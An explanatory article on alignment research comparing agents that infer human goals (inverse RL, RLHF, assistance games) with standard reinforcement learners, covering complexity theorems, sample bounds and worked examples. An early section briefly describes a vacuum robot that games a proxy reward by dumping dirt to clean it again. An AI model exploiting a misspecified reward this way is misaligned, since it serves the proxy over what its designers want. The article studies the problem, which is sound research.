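# Does learning from inferred human goals cost capability compared with standard reinforcement learning?

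## What is compared: agents given a goal and agents that infer it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that acts) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In standard RL, a designer supplies the rule that produces this number, so the agent is given its goal and only has to learn how to reach it. In other methods, the agent starts without such a rule and estimates what people want by observing what they do or collecting their judgements about which of two results is better.

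An agent that infers its goal might learn more slowly or perform worse than a standard reinforcement learner, because it must learn both what the goal is and how to achieve it. It might also do better at what its designers want, because designers often specify the wrong reward, and an agent that gets very good at maximizing the wrong reward is not very useful to them.

### Agents that receive a reward

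The usual mathematical setting for RL is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines with five parts. The first two are a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R assigns a number to each such step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might record the robot's position, the location of the dirt and the remaining charge, and the actions are driving, sucking up dirt and emptying the bin.

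A rule for choosing actions in each state is a policy, written π. Its score is the total discounted reward it can expect:

J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

A standard reinforcement learner usually starts without knowing the transition rule. It tries an action, observes the next state and the reward, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher totals. Each try uses one environment sample. So an agent with a correct reward function still has nearly everything to learn. For example, a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss has a complete and accurate goal, but it still has to learn how to play.

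The true reward scores outcomes by what the person actually wants. The designer writes down a proxy reward, which causes trouble when it differs from the true reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again repeatedly, so more practice makes the robot better at doing this.

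*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's 2021 doctoral dissertation, distinguishes between not knowing how the environment works and not knowing the goal. With enough data, an agent can learn how its environment works. It cannot learn the goal that way unless someone adds an assumption about how goals show up in behaviour. Without such an assumption, a robot given the wrong goal could not discover its designer's mistake by itself. For example, it could vacuum the same flat for years without finding out whether the owner minds the noise at night.

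### Agents that infer the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas RL looks for behaviour that does well on a given reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in a survey, describe IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which spares the designer from specifying the reward by hand. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, now often called the feasible reward set. This set always has more than one member. For example, it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. An IRL method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the candidates.

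One common choice is Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each possible goal θ, and with a human model, an assumption about how a person's goal produces the person's actions. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation uses the standard one:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp( β × Q(s, a; θ) )

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, if θ is the goal. β measures how reliably people act on their goals. At β = 0 they act at random, so their behaviour gives no evidence about their goals, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. To form its belief, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability, under that goal, of every action it has seen, then rescales the results to sum to one.

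An agent can act well on a goal without inferring it exactly. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward function, but whose policy performs close to the expert's level on that unknown reward, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A fair test of an inferring agent therefore measures the reward it earns rather than how accurately it infers the goal.

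In preference-based RL the evidence consists of comparisons. A person looks at two clips of the vacuum robot at work, or two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. The designer then fits a reward model, a function that gives each outcome a score, so that a higher score means a higher chance of winning the comparison. In the usual form, the probability that A beats B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) )

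Ordinary RL then maximises the fitted score. For language models, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Once the designer stops updating the reward model, the agent is a standard reinforcement learner again, with a proxy built from people's judgements instead of a programmer's formula. This proxy can also be faulty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that approval of single outputs tends to neglect their later consequences.

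Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the assistance game in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot act in the same world, and the next state depends on both their actions. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), but only the human observes the parameter θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and learns more about it from what the human does. It should learn what the human wants without coming to want the same things for itself. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should conclude that this person wants coffee.

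Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players can act optimally using only the current state of the world and the robot's current belief about θ. This makes the game a partially observed MDP (POMDP), in which part of the state, here the goal, is hidden. So a robot in an assistance game can act while it is still unsure of the goal. It may ask a question, or hold back from a step that would be bad under some of the goals it still considers possible.

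### The goal-inference cost

Suppose that one agent receives the true reward and learns the policy π_given, and that another has to infer the reward and learns π_infer. Both get the same number n of environment samples and the same amount c of computation. The inferring agent also gets m human queries, meaning judgements or demonstrations from people. The goal-inference cost is the average difference in true reward:

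C(n, c, m) = E_θ[ J_θ(π_given) − J_θ(π_infer) ]

J_θ(π) is the reward that policy π earns when the true goal is θ, and the average is over the goals people might have. Both agents' scores come from the true reward, regardless of what they trained on. Otherwise each agent would look best by its own standard, and the comparison would mean little.

The agent that infers its goal can be at a disadvantage in four ways. It may need more environment samples to reach the same level, for instance because an early mistake about the goal leads it to practise the wrong thing. It uses human queries and the other agent uses none, although the formula ignores the human effort of writing that agent's reward. It may need more computation because it has to plan for many possible goals at once, and exact planning in assistance games is generally intractable. Finally, it may perform worse however large n, c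 and m become. This remaining gap is zero if people's behaviour eventually reveals the goal well enough to act on, and positive if some difference between goals matters to the outcome but never shows in what people do.

An agent that catches up after a tenth more practice is very different from one that stops improving early, but a single measurement halfway through training might not distinguish them.

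*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines a closely related quantity called assistance regret. A human and an assistant play the same kind of game for many rounds, and assistance regret is the shortfall of their total reward against what the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would earn, or against a set fraction of that amount. Even in that best pair, the assistant sees only the human's action and never the goal. Assistance regret therefore includes the reward lost while the two learn to understand each other, but not the reward lost for lack of information that the human's actions could never have conveyed. The goal-inference cost includes both.

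The formula also assumes that a true reward exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) challenges this with an argument from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values have no common measure. If so, a person may have no single utility function, and uncertainty about which one they have would be misplaced. Where that objection holds, C has no definite value. The experiments that compare the two kinds of agent mostly avoid the problem by fixing a reward in advance and hiding it from the agent that has to infer it.

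The formula compares the agent that infers its goal with an agent given the true reward, which is the most demanding baseline. In practice, the alternative to inference is often an agent given a faulty proxy, and sometimes an agent with no information about the goal. Inference can reduce capability relative to one of these baselines and increase it relative to another, as a very small example can show.

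### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a two-move game about office supplies. First the human makes either two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Every paperclip is worth θ and every staple 1 − θ. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The averages that follow are calculated from this set-up and count only the robot's batch.

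Ninety paperclips are worth 90θ, and ninety staples are worth 90(1 − θ). The mixed batch is worth 50θ + 50(1 − θ) = 50 for any θ.

A robot that knows θ makes paperclips when 90θ exceeds 50, which happens when θ is above 5/9. It makes staples when θ is below 4/9, and the mixed batch in between. The paperclip range contributes the integral of 90θ from 5/9 to 1, which is 45 × (1 − 25/81) = 31.11. By symmetry, the staple range contributes the same. The middle band has width 1/9 and contributes 50/9 = 5.56, so the total is 67.78.

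Now suppose the robot does not know θ but first sees the human make two of whichever item is worth more. If it sees two paperclips, it can conclude that θ lies between 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 3/4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot which will learn nothing more does best to act as if θ equalled its mean. The robot therefore makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 90 × 3/4 = 67.5 on average, against 50 for the mixed batch. By symmetry, if it sees two staples, it makes 90 staples, also worth 67.5 on average. The goal-inference cost is therefore 0.28, about 0.4% of what the fully informed robot earns.

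A robot with no information has a mean θ of 1/2. Either single-item batch is worth 90 × 1/2 = 45 on average and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot chooses the mixed batch.

Finally, suppose the designer writes a proxy reward that counts only paperclips, as if θ were 1, when θ could be anything. The robot makes 90 paperclips every time, and the true reward averages 90 × 1/2 = 45.

| What the robot has to go on | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.52 | θ = 0.9 | Average over all θ |
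|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true θ | 81 | 50 | 81 | 67.78 |
| The human's two items | 81 | 46.8 | 81 | 67.5 |
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A proxy that counts only paperclips | 9 | 46.8 | 81 | 45 |

The robot that watches the human scores 0.28 lower than the robot that knows θ, 17.5 higher than the robot with no information, and 22.5 higher than the robot with the faulty proxy. Inferring goals can therefore appear to lower or raise performance, depending on which robot is used for comparison.

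The table also gives a limit on the loss from not knowing θ, which is the gap between knowing θ and knowing nothing, 67.78 − 50 = 17.78. If its prior and its human model are right, an inferring agent that plans well cannot lose more than this on average, because it can always ignore the evidence and hedge. Here the human's one small move recovers 17.5 of the 17.78. The limit is smaller when the hedge is better. If the robot could make 80 of each item instead of 50, hedging would earn 80 and full knowledge 81.11, so the limit would be 1.11. Not knowing the goal causes a large loss when no action does reasonably well under every goal.

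The robot with the proxy has no such floor. It scores 45, while the robot with no information scores 50, because it commits everything to a goal that may be wrong. When θ is 0.1, it earns 9 of a possible 81. An RL agent with the wrong reward can therefore do worse than an agent that knows nothing about the goal and plans accordingly.

That comparison assumes the proxy is unrelated to what the person wants, but real designers usually get something right. If people who write "only paperclips count" do tend to prefer paperclips, so that their true θ averages some higher number μ, the proxy robot earns 90μ, which exceeds the hedging robot's 50 once μ passes 5/9. It never earns more than the robot that watches the human, which makes the same ninety paperclips for everyone who prefers paperclips and switches to staples for anyone who does not. Those two robots earn the same only if nobody in the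 group prefers staples. Some errors in a proxy also do no harm. Any assumed θ above 5/9 leads to the same ninety paperclips, so a designer who writes 1 where the truth is 0.6 loses nothing. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation proposes to use this partial reliability through inverse reward design, in which the robot treats the written reward as one more piece of evidence about the goal.

### Teaching by demonstration

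The 0.28 that remains comes entirely from people who are nearly indifferent. For example, when θ = 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 to the human and one of each is worth 1, so a human who considers only the current move makes two paperclips. The robot then makes ninety more, worth 46.8, when the mixed batch would have been worth 50. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot takes this as a sign of indifference and makes the mixed batch. The human loses 0.04 on the first move but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

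Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out that the pair does best if the human makes one of each item whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554. If both players make only paperclips, they produce 92, worth 92θ. If both make the mixture, they produce 51 of each item, worth 51. The two are equal at θ = 51/92, so the human should switch there. With this strategy, the average value of the robot's output rises to 67.7776, against 67.7778 for a robot that knows θ. The average value of the human's own output falls from 1.5 to 1.494. Almost all of the small remaining loss therefore comes from the human making slightly less valuable items.

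This is teaching by demonstration, in which a person does the task a little less well to show what they want from it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe the same tension in general terms, since every action in an assistance game both earns reward and carries a signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some games, a human does better by departing from expert behaviour even when the robot assumes expert demonstrations. They therefore expect experienced users to teach, whatever the robot's designers assumed.

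They also tested how much teaching helps in a simulated grid world. An algorithm playing the human steered a robot for the first half of an episode, after which the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The robot ran a standard IRL algorithm. An expert demonstrator drove straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. A teaching demonstrator visited each of the good areas. They measured regret relative to a robot that knows the true reward, which is the same as the goal-inference cost. Over 500 randomly drawn goals, Hadfield-Menell's dissertation reports an average regret of 11.3 with expert demonstrations and 0.2 with teaching when the reward had three features, and 16.1 and 4.3 when it had ten. The algorithm playing the human knew how the robot learned, so the figures show what a very good teacher could achieve.

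In the same experiment, the robot did best when it assumed the human's behaviour was moderately noisy. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, and when it assumed perfect behaviour it could not tell apart the many goals that predicted the same path.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a starker version of that second problem in a block-building game. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks already stand one on top of the other. The human places the third block and the robot the fourth. Under shape A, the only good next move is a block at the side. Under shape B, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. Let b be the robot's initial probability for shape A. If the robot assumes a human who simply builds well, a block at the side has probability 1 under A and 1/2 under B, so Bayes' rule raises the robot's probability for A to

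b / ( b + (1 − b)/2 ) = 2b / (1 + b)

and no higher. Starting from b = 0.3, it reaches only 0.46. The robot still thinks B more likely and completes B. A block on top would have pointed to B as well. A human who wants shape A therefore has no move that stops the robot from building the wrong thing, and assuming a more rational human does not help, since the calculation already supposes that the human never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling.

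The ceiling disappears if the robot takes into account that the person may be teaching it. Someone who wanted B and knew the robot was watching would put the block on top, because that move is unambiguous. A block at the side therefore indicates A, and the robot can identify the right shape after one move, whatever it believed at the start.

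## The view that inferring the goal makes the problem harder

Standard RL is the special case of learning from inferred goals in which only one goal is possible, so inferring the goal cannot be easier in general. A stronger claim is that it is much harder and that better design cannot remove the extra difficulty. Supporters of this claim can cite theorems about computation, which limits how well an agent can plan, and about data, which limits how fast it can learn.

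### Planning with a hidden goal

An agent that sees the whole state can plan in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. It needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but nobody has found a polynomial-time method, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Both results date from 1987. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) shows that planning for two agents that share a reward but make separate observations is NEXP-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time method for certain. Exact planning for them most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem.

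The two-agent problem is so hard because neither agent knows what the other has seen. Each needs a table that lists an action for every possible history of observations, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. The tables also have to be compatible. In the proof, each agent sees one square of a huge grid and names a tile for it, without knowing which square the other sees. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if their tables describe the same consistent tiling of the whole grid.

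In an assistance game, however, the only private information is the human's goal θ, which stays the same throughout, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a POMDP. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each move, the coordinator tells the robot which action to take and tells the human which action to take for each goal the human might have. Each hidden state pairs a state of the world with a goal, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states, or 10,000 if there are 1,000 states of the world and 10 goals.

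The number of hidden states is manageable, but the number of moves is not. A set of instructions assigns one of the human's |A_H| actions to each of the |Θ| goals, and the coordinator combines it with one of the robot's |A_R| actions. So the number of moves to consider at each step is

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

With 5 human actions, 5 robot actions and 10 possible goals, there are 5¹⁰ × 5 = 5¹¹, or about 49 million, joint moves to compare, because each one specifies a human action for every goal. An eleventh goal would multiply that number by five. If both players knew the goal, they would have only 25 joint moves to compare.

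Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this explosion in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Exact planning for a POMDP works backwards from the last step, building conditional plans for the robot. Each plan consists of an action to take now and a follow-up plan for each thing the human might do. For each plan, the planner stores the value α of following it from each combination of world state and goal. Malik and colleagues noticed that these stored values are enough to predict what the human will do.

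Take one candidate plan σ, in which the robot does a_R now and continues with the follow-up plan v(a_H) if the human does a_H. Suppose the world state and the goal together are s. The value to the human of each action is then

Q(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) × α(s′)

where the sum runs over next states s′, T is the probability of reaching s′, and α is the stored value of the follow-up plan v(a_H). The human knows the goal, so they can pick the action with the highest Q. The planner does the same calculation, records the result as the value of σ at s, and moves on to the next goal.

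This works because the goals do not interfere with each other. Once the robot's plan is fixed, what the human would do if they wanted soup has no effect on the value of what they would do if they wanted a sandwich. If b(θ) is the robot's probability for each goal, the best set of instructions therefore has the value

max Σ b(θ) Q(θ, a_θ) = Σ b(θ) max Q(θ, a)

The left side searches over all sets of instructions, while the right side finds the best action for each goal separately. In the example, the right side needs 10 × 5 = 50 values of Q for each plan and world state, while the left side compares about 9.8 million sets of instructions. The planner now chooses only among the robot's 5 actions. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal. Their method also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the planner knows how the human's choices depend on Q.

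Malik and colleagues tested their method on a cooking game in which a human wants one of several meals and the robot does not know which. At each step, both players add an ingredient or do nothing, and they earn a reward of 1 if they make the right meal. They report that with two ingredients and two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and theirs took 0.07. With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four, the standard method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while theirs solved the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds.

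So the exponential growth with the number of goals came from one way of writing the problem down. The hardness of POMDPs remains, because the robot's plans still branch on everything it might see the human do. If the robot and the human each have five actions, there are 5 one-step robot plans, 5⁶ = 15,625 two-step plans and 5³¹, about 5 × 10²¹, three-step plans. Planners can discard the plans that are never best, but the number left can still grow very fast. A robot that knows the goal avoids this, because it can find the best action for each state once and reuse it however it got there. Without knowing the goal, it needs a best action for each belief it might hold, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

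The problem is also hard when the human does not react to the robot. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proved that finding an assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete even if the person follows a fixed rule for each goal and the world itself contains no chance events. Their proof uses a logical formula made of many clauses, in which the person and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false. The person's hidden goal is to make one particular clause true, but they set their own variables by coin flip, so their behaviour reveals nothing about which clause it is. To be certain of success, the assistant needs a strategy that makes every clause true however the coins land, and deciding whether one exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. An assistant that knew the goal would only have to make that one clause true.

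### What behaviour leaves open

The zero reward, which fits any behaviour, is only the most extreme member of the feasible reward set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that describes the whole set for a task with H steps. A reward function fits an expert's behaviour exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − c(s, a)

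at each step. V can assign any number to each state at each step, except that it is zero once the task is over, and E[V(s′)] is its average over the states that action a may lead to. The term c(s, a) is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. Metelli and colleagues also require every reward to lie between −1 and 1. If V and c are both zero, the formula gives the zero reward.

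In a task with a single step, this becomes r = V − c. Suppose a person vacuums when they could have waited. Vacuuming might be worth 1 and waiting −1, or vacuuming 0.1 and waiting 0, or both might be worth nothing. A person who always makes the best choice will act the same way under the first two rewards, so watching them longer will not tell the two apart. Modeling the person as noisy lets us infer more, since someone who hardly cares should make more mistakes. But the information then comes partly from the assumption about mistakes, and a wrong assumption leads to inferring the wrong goal.

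An agent can do well at the same task, vacuuming, without knowing which of these rewards is the true one. The ambiguity matters when the agent has options that the person did not. It caused the small loss in the paperclip game, where the robot had different batches to choose from.

One might respond by having the agent recover the entire feasible set, and so keep every possibility open. Metelli and colleagues worked out how much data this takes. Their agent can try any action in any state and see where it leads. It has to estimate the set so accurately that every reward in the true set has a match in the estimated one, and the other way round, with no reward off by more than ε in any state. If it may fail with probability δ, and there are S states and A actions, it needs at least on the order of

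(H³SA / ε²) × ( log(1/δ) + S )

samples. For comparison, learning to act well on one known reward takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms. With the constants that Metelli and colleagues prove, the bracket is ½ log(1/δ) + S/5. For 100 states and δ = 0.01, that is 2.3 + 20, so the extra term makes the bound almost ten times larger.

The extra S comes from having to estimate E[V(s′)] accurately for every possible V. It does not come from studying the person, since the bound applies even to an agent that already knows exactly what the expert does in every state. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 end states, each worth between 0 and 1. If the agent knows what each is worth, it only needs to estimate the average value of taking the action, and about a hundred tries give this to within roughly 0.05, however many end states there are. If the estimate has to be accurate whatever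 the end states are worth, the agent needs to estimate the probability of each one, and the number of tries grows in proportion to the number of end states.

Metelli and colleagues proved that an agent with an accurate estimate of the set of consistent goals can also act well, with an error that grows in proportion to H. They left open whether the agent needs such an estimate to act well, a question Zhao, Wang and Bai later studied. Their bound therefore shows that it is harder to recover all the consistent goals, but does not by itself show that it is harder to satisfy the person.

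They also give an example in which data helps less than one would expect. An expert chooses an action that makes one outcome very slightly more likely than another, and the agent assumes that rewards depend only on the state. If the agent slightly underestimates that probability and puts it below one half, it concludes that the expert prefers the other outcome. However small the error, some rewards in the true set are then at least 1 away from every reward in the estimated set, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the task the agent watched, this mistake loses almost no reward, because the expert's action hardly changes the odds. In a new task where the agent could choose the outcome directly, it would choose the wrong one.

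### Exploring before the goal is known

An agent that does not yet know its goal may still have to explore, and it cannot focus on the parts of the world that matter for that goal. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied an extreme version of this problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent first explores without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly chosen to be as difficult as possible, and must produce a good policy without exploring further.

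For each state and each step, Jin and colleagues' algorithm sets a reward for being in that state at that step and none for being anywhere else, then uses an ordinary RL method to learn how to get there. It picks at random among the learned policies, follows them to collect data, and uses the data to estimate how the world works. Once it receives a reward function, it plans with that estimate. Jin and colleagues proved that the number of episodes has to grow with S², where S is the number of states, whereas with a known reward it grows with S. As with the feasible reward set, this is because being ready for any reward means learning the probability of every outcome. If a robot needs 1,000 episodes to learn one known task in a flat with 100 positions, it might need around 100,000 to be ready for any task.

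Their lower bound applies only to an agent that has to be ready for every possible reward. Jin and colleagues asked whether an agent would need fewer episodes for a single reward that is fixed in advance and hidden during exploration. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that it would. If the possible rewards are fixed beforehand and there are not too many of them, exploring without seeing them takes about as many episodes as learning a single known reward, at least when the required accuracy is high. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, confirmed that the extra factor of S is unavoidable when any reward is possible. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the case in between, where the agent has a list of M candidate rewards and has to learn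 a good policy for each.

| What the agent must be ready for | Episodes, ignoring constants and smaller logarithms | Cost relative to one goal when S = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One known goal | SAH³/ε² | 1 |
| 1,000 listed goals | SAH³ log M/ε² | about 7 |
| Any possible reward | S²AH³/ε² | 100 |

The work of preparing for a list of possible goals grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose a goal consists of ten features, each of which matters to one of ten degrees. That gives 10¹⁰ possible goals, and preparing for all of them takes about 23 times as much work as preparing for one. In a world with 100 states, the list would need about 10⁴³ goals before the work increased by the full factor of 100.

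However, the list has to be known in advance. For an agent that explores with no idea of the goal, Ridel and Cohen's bound contains an additional term, S²AH⁴/ε. Comparing this bound with the last row of the table shows that their method provably needs less exploration than preparing for everything only when ε is below about 1/H. In a ten-step task with at most 1 reward per step, that means coming within about 0.1 of the best possible total of 10. Chen and Zhang's algorithm doesn't have this restriction, because it uses the list to decide where to explore. This favours an agent that starts with a reasonable idea of what people might want over one that tries to assume nothing.

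The factor of S is therefore mostly avoidable for an agent that serves one person with one settled goal. But these guarantees require that the goal not depend on what the agent found while exploring, and people often decide what they want after seeing what is available. The bounds also assume that the agent eventually receives the goal in full. They count environment samples but not the human queries needed to learn the goal.

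### Hard cases and ordinary ones

The main reply to the complexity results is that they describe the worst case, and ordinary people don't behave that way. Fern and colleagues make this point about their own theorem, calling the cases in their proof "quite pathological" because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late. Ordinary actions, such as walking towards the kitchen, reveal more.

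A more restricted model supports this. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant offers help with one particular action. If the person considers that action good, they accept and the assistant earns 1. Otherwise, they do something else and lose nothing. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done so far, and offers the action that is acceptable under the largest share of them, weighted by how likely each goal was at the start.

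Each refusal at least halves the total probability of the goals on the assistant's list. When the person refuses the offered action and does something else, the assistant removes every goal that made the offer acceptable and keeps only goals that fit what the person did. The assistant always offers the action that fits the largest share of the probability, so the removed goals were at least as probable in total as the remaining ones. The assistant never removes the true goal, so with 1,000 equally likely goals the person can refuse at most nine times, because ten halvings would leave less probability than the true goal has by itself. An assistant that knew the goal would get no refusals, so inferring the goal adds at most nine refusals, however long the task lasts.

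Finding the best policy in this restricted model is still PSPACE-complete. Complexity classes measure how hard it is to find the best policy, which may be only slightly better than one that is easy to find. Fern and colleagues also saw this in tests, where assistants using simple rules based on the same idea greatly reduced the work people had to do in two small games and in finding folders on a computer. Having the assistants search further ahead improved results slightly and took much more computation.

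The reply is weaker when mistakes can do serious harm. In Fern and colleagues' model, a wrong offer does no harm, but in the cooking game a wrong ingredient can ruin the meal. Malik and colleagues compared the best joint plan with a simpler one, in which the human cooks as if alone and the robot infers the recipe from that. With three ingredients, pairs using the joint plan made the right meal every time, while pairs using the simpler plan failed up to half the time. In the joint plan, the human used the first turn to show the robot which meal to make. A human who wanted soup started with tomatoes, which the sandwich does not need, and one who wanted a sandwich did nothing. In this game, acting well required some of the extra computation.

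Standard RL has to approximate too. Planning with a known goal takes time polynomial in the number of states, but chess has far too many states to list, so a chess program cannot plan exactly either. Since both methods approximate in practice, a hidden goal reduces capability to the extent that it makes the approximation worse. In the cooking game with four ingredients and four recipes, an approximate planner using Malik and colleagues' shortcut averaged 0.63 after 30,000 simulated runs, where a correct meal is worth 1. The same kind of planner averaged 0.43 without the shortcut. These scores combine the loss from not knowing the recipe with the loss from a short search, so they do not isolate the effect of the hidden goal. Four recipes are also far fewer than the possible goals in a building game such as Minecraft.

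## The view that the extra cost is small in theory

The bounds for reward-free exploration apply to an agent that gathers all its experience before it learns anything about the goal. An agent that can ask people questions while it practises has an easier task, and two papers conclude that this task is only a little harder than standard RL. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) studies learning from comparisons, and *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) studies learning from demonstrations.

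### From comparisons to rewards

Comparisons carry less information than rewards, because the rewards of two outcomes determine which one a person would prefer, but a list of preferences does not determine the rewards. Wang and colleagues proved that an ordinary RL algorithm can still run on comparisons if an interface sits between the algorithm and the person. The algorithm trains as usual, and the interface gives it a reward for each thing it does. The interface asks the person a question only when it cannot work out the reward.

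The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions, one for every goal the designer thinks possible, and one reference attempt at the task, produced by acting at random. When the RL algorithm requests a reward for a new attempt, the interface computes how much better than the reference the attempt is under each candidate. If all the candidates give nearly the same answer, the interface returns that answer without consulting the person. If they disagree, the person compares the new attempt with the reference many times. The interface converts the share of comparisons the new attempt wins into a reward difference, returns it to the algorithm, and deletes the candidates that fit the person's answers badly.

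The conversion uses a link function σ, which turns the difference between two attempts' rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first. In the usual model of comparisons, σ is the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so if people prefer the first attempt 73% of the time, its reward is 1 higher than the second's.

Suppose the owner of a vacuum robot cares about the dust it collects and the noise it makes, and only the weights on these two are unknown. Once the owner has judged one loud, thorough clean and one quiet, partial one, all the weights that still fit those judgments give nearly the same score to any other clean. The robot can then practise for months without asking the owner anything else. Small errors in the estimated rewards do little harm, because in a task of H steps, an error of at most ε/H per step changes the total reward by at most ε.

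Their Theorem 4 covers any RL algorithm that tolerates reward errors of size g and needs C environment samples to come within ε of the best policy. With the interface, the algorithm still needs C environment samples. The number of comparisons people have to make is on the order of

d² / (α² g²)

ignoring logarithms. Here α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences, and d measures how complicated the possible rewards are. Roughly, d is the length of the longest series of questions in which each answer could still be a surprise to someone who knew the earlier ones. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten known features, d is about 10, regardless of how many states the task has.

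Two simpler designs do worse. Asking a person to judge everything the algorithm does makes the human work grow with the amount of practice. Learning the whole reward function first requires exploring the environment to find attempts worth judging, which brings back the extra practice needed for reward-free exploration. The interface avoids this because the RL algorithm already decides where to explore.

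In a task with 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, standard RL needs on the order of H³SA/ε² = 500,000 episodes to come within 1 of the best total reward. If people compare single steps, the rewards differ by at most 1, so 1/α² is about 26. With ten features and g = ε/H = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 26 × 100 = 260,000 comparisons. With 10,000 states and the same ten features, standard RL would need 50 million episodes, but the number of comparisons would still be 260,000.

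The result is much less favourable when the reward has no structure. If each of the 500 state-action pairs can have any reward, d is about 500 and the formula gives 650 million comparisons, or 1,300 per episode. Much of that total comes from the generality of the proof. Asking about each pair separately until its reward is accurate to 0.1 would take about 26 × 100 comparisons per pair, or 1.3 million in total, which is still more than two per episode. The number of environment samples therefore stays constant only because people do the extra work of making comparisons.

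### The cost of lopsided comparisons

The factor 1/α² becomes very large when people compare whole attempts, whose total rewards can differ by as much as H. Here α is the slope of the logistic curve at a difference of H, which is 1/(eᴴ + 2 + e⁻ᴴ). This makes 1/α² about 26 for H = 1, 23,000 for H = 5 and 485 million for H = 10.

This happens because when one attempt is much better than another, comparing them gives little information about the size of the difference. If one attempt is better by 9, the worse one wins about one comparison in 8,100. If it is better by 10, the worse one wins about one in 22,000. Telling these two cases apart takes tens of thousands of comparisons. A few dozen are enough to tell a difference of 0 from a difference of 1, because the win rates are 50% and 73%.

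For the logistic curve, 1/α² also overstates the number of comparisons needed to measure a difference. Nearly certain results vary little by chance, so that number grows with 1/α instead. Later bounds reflect this. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that regret, the total reward lost while learning, grows at most with √(κT) over T rounds, where κ is 1/α.

 

Under the bound in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the average loss per round falls below ε after about κ/ε² rounds, so the factor is 1/α rather than 1/α². This factor is still large. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which κ is 22,028 for a reward difference of 10.

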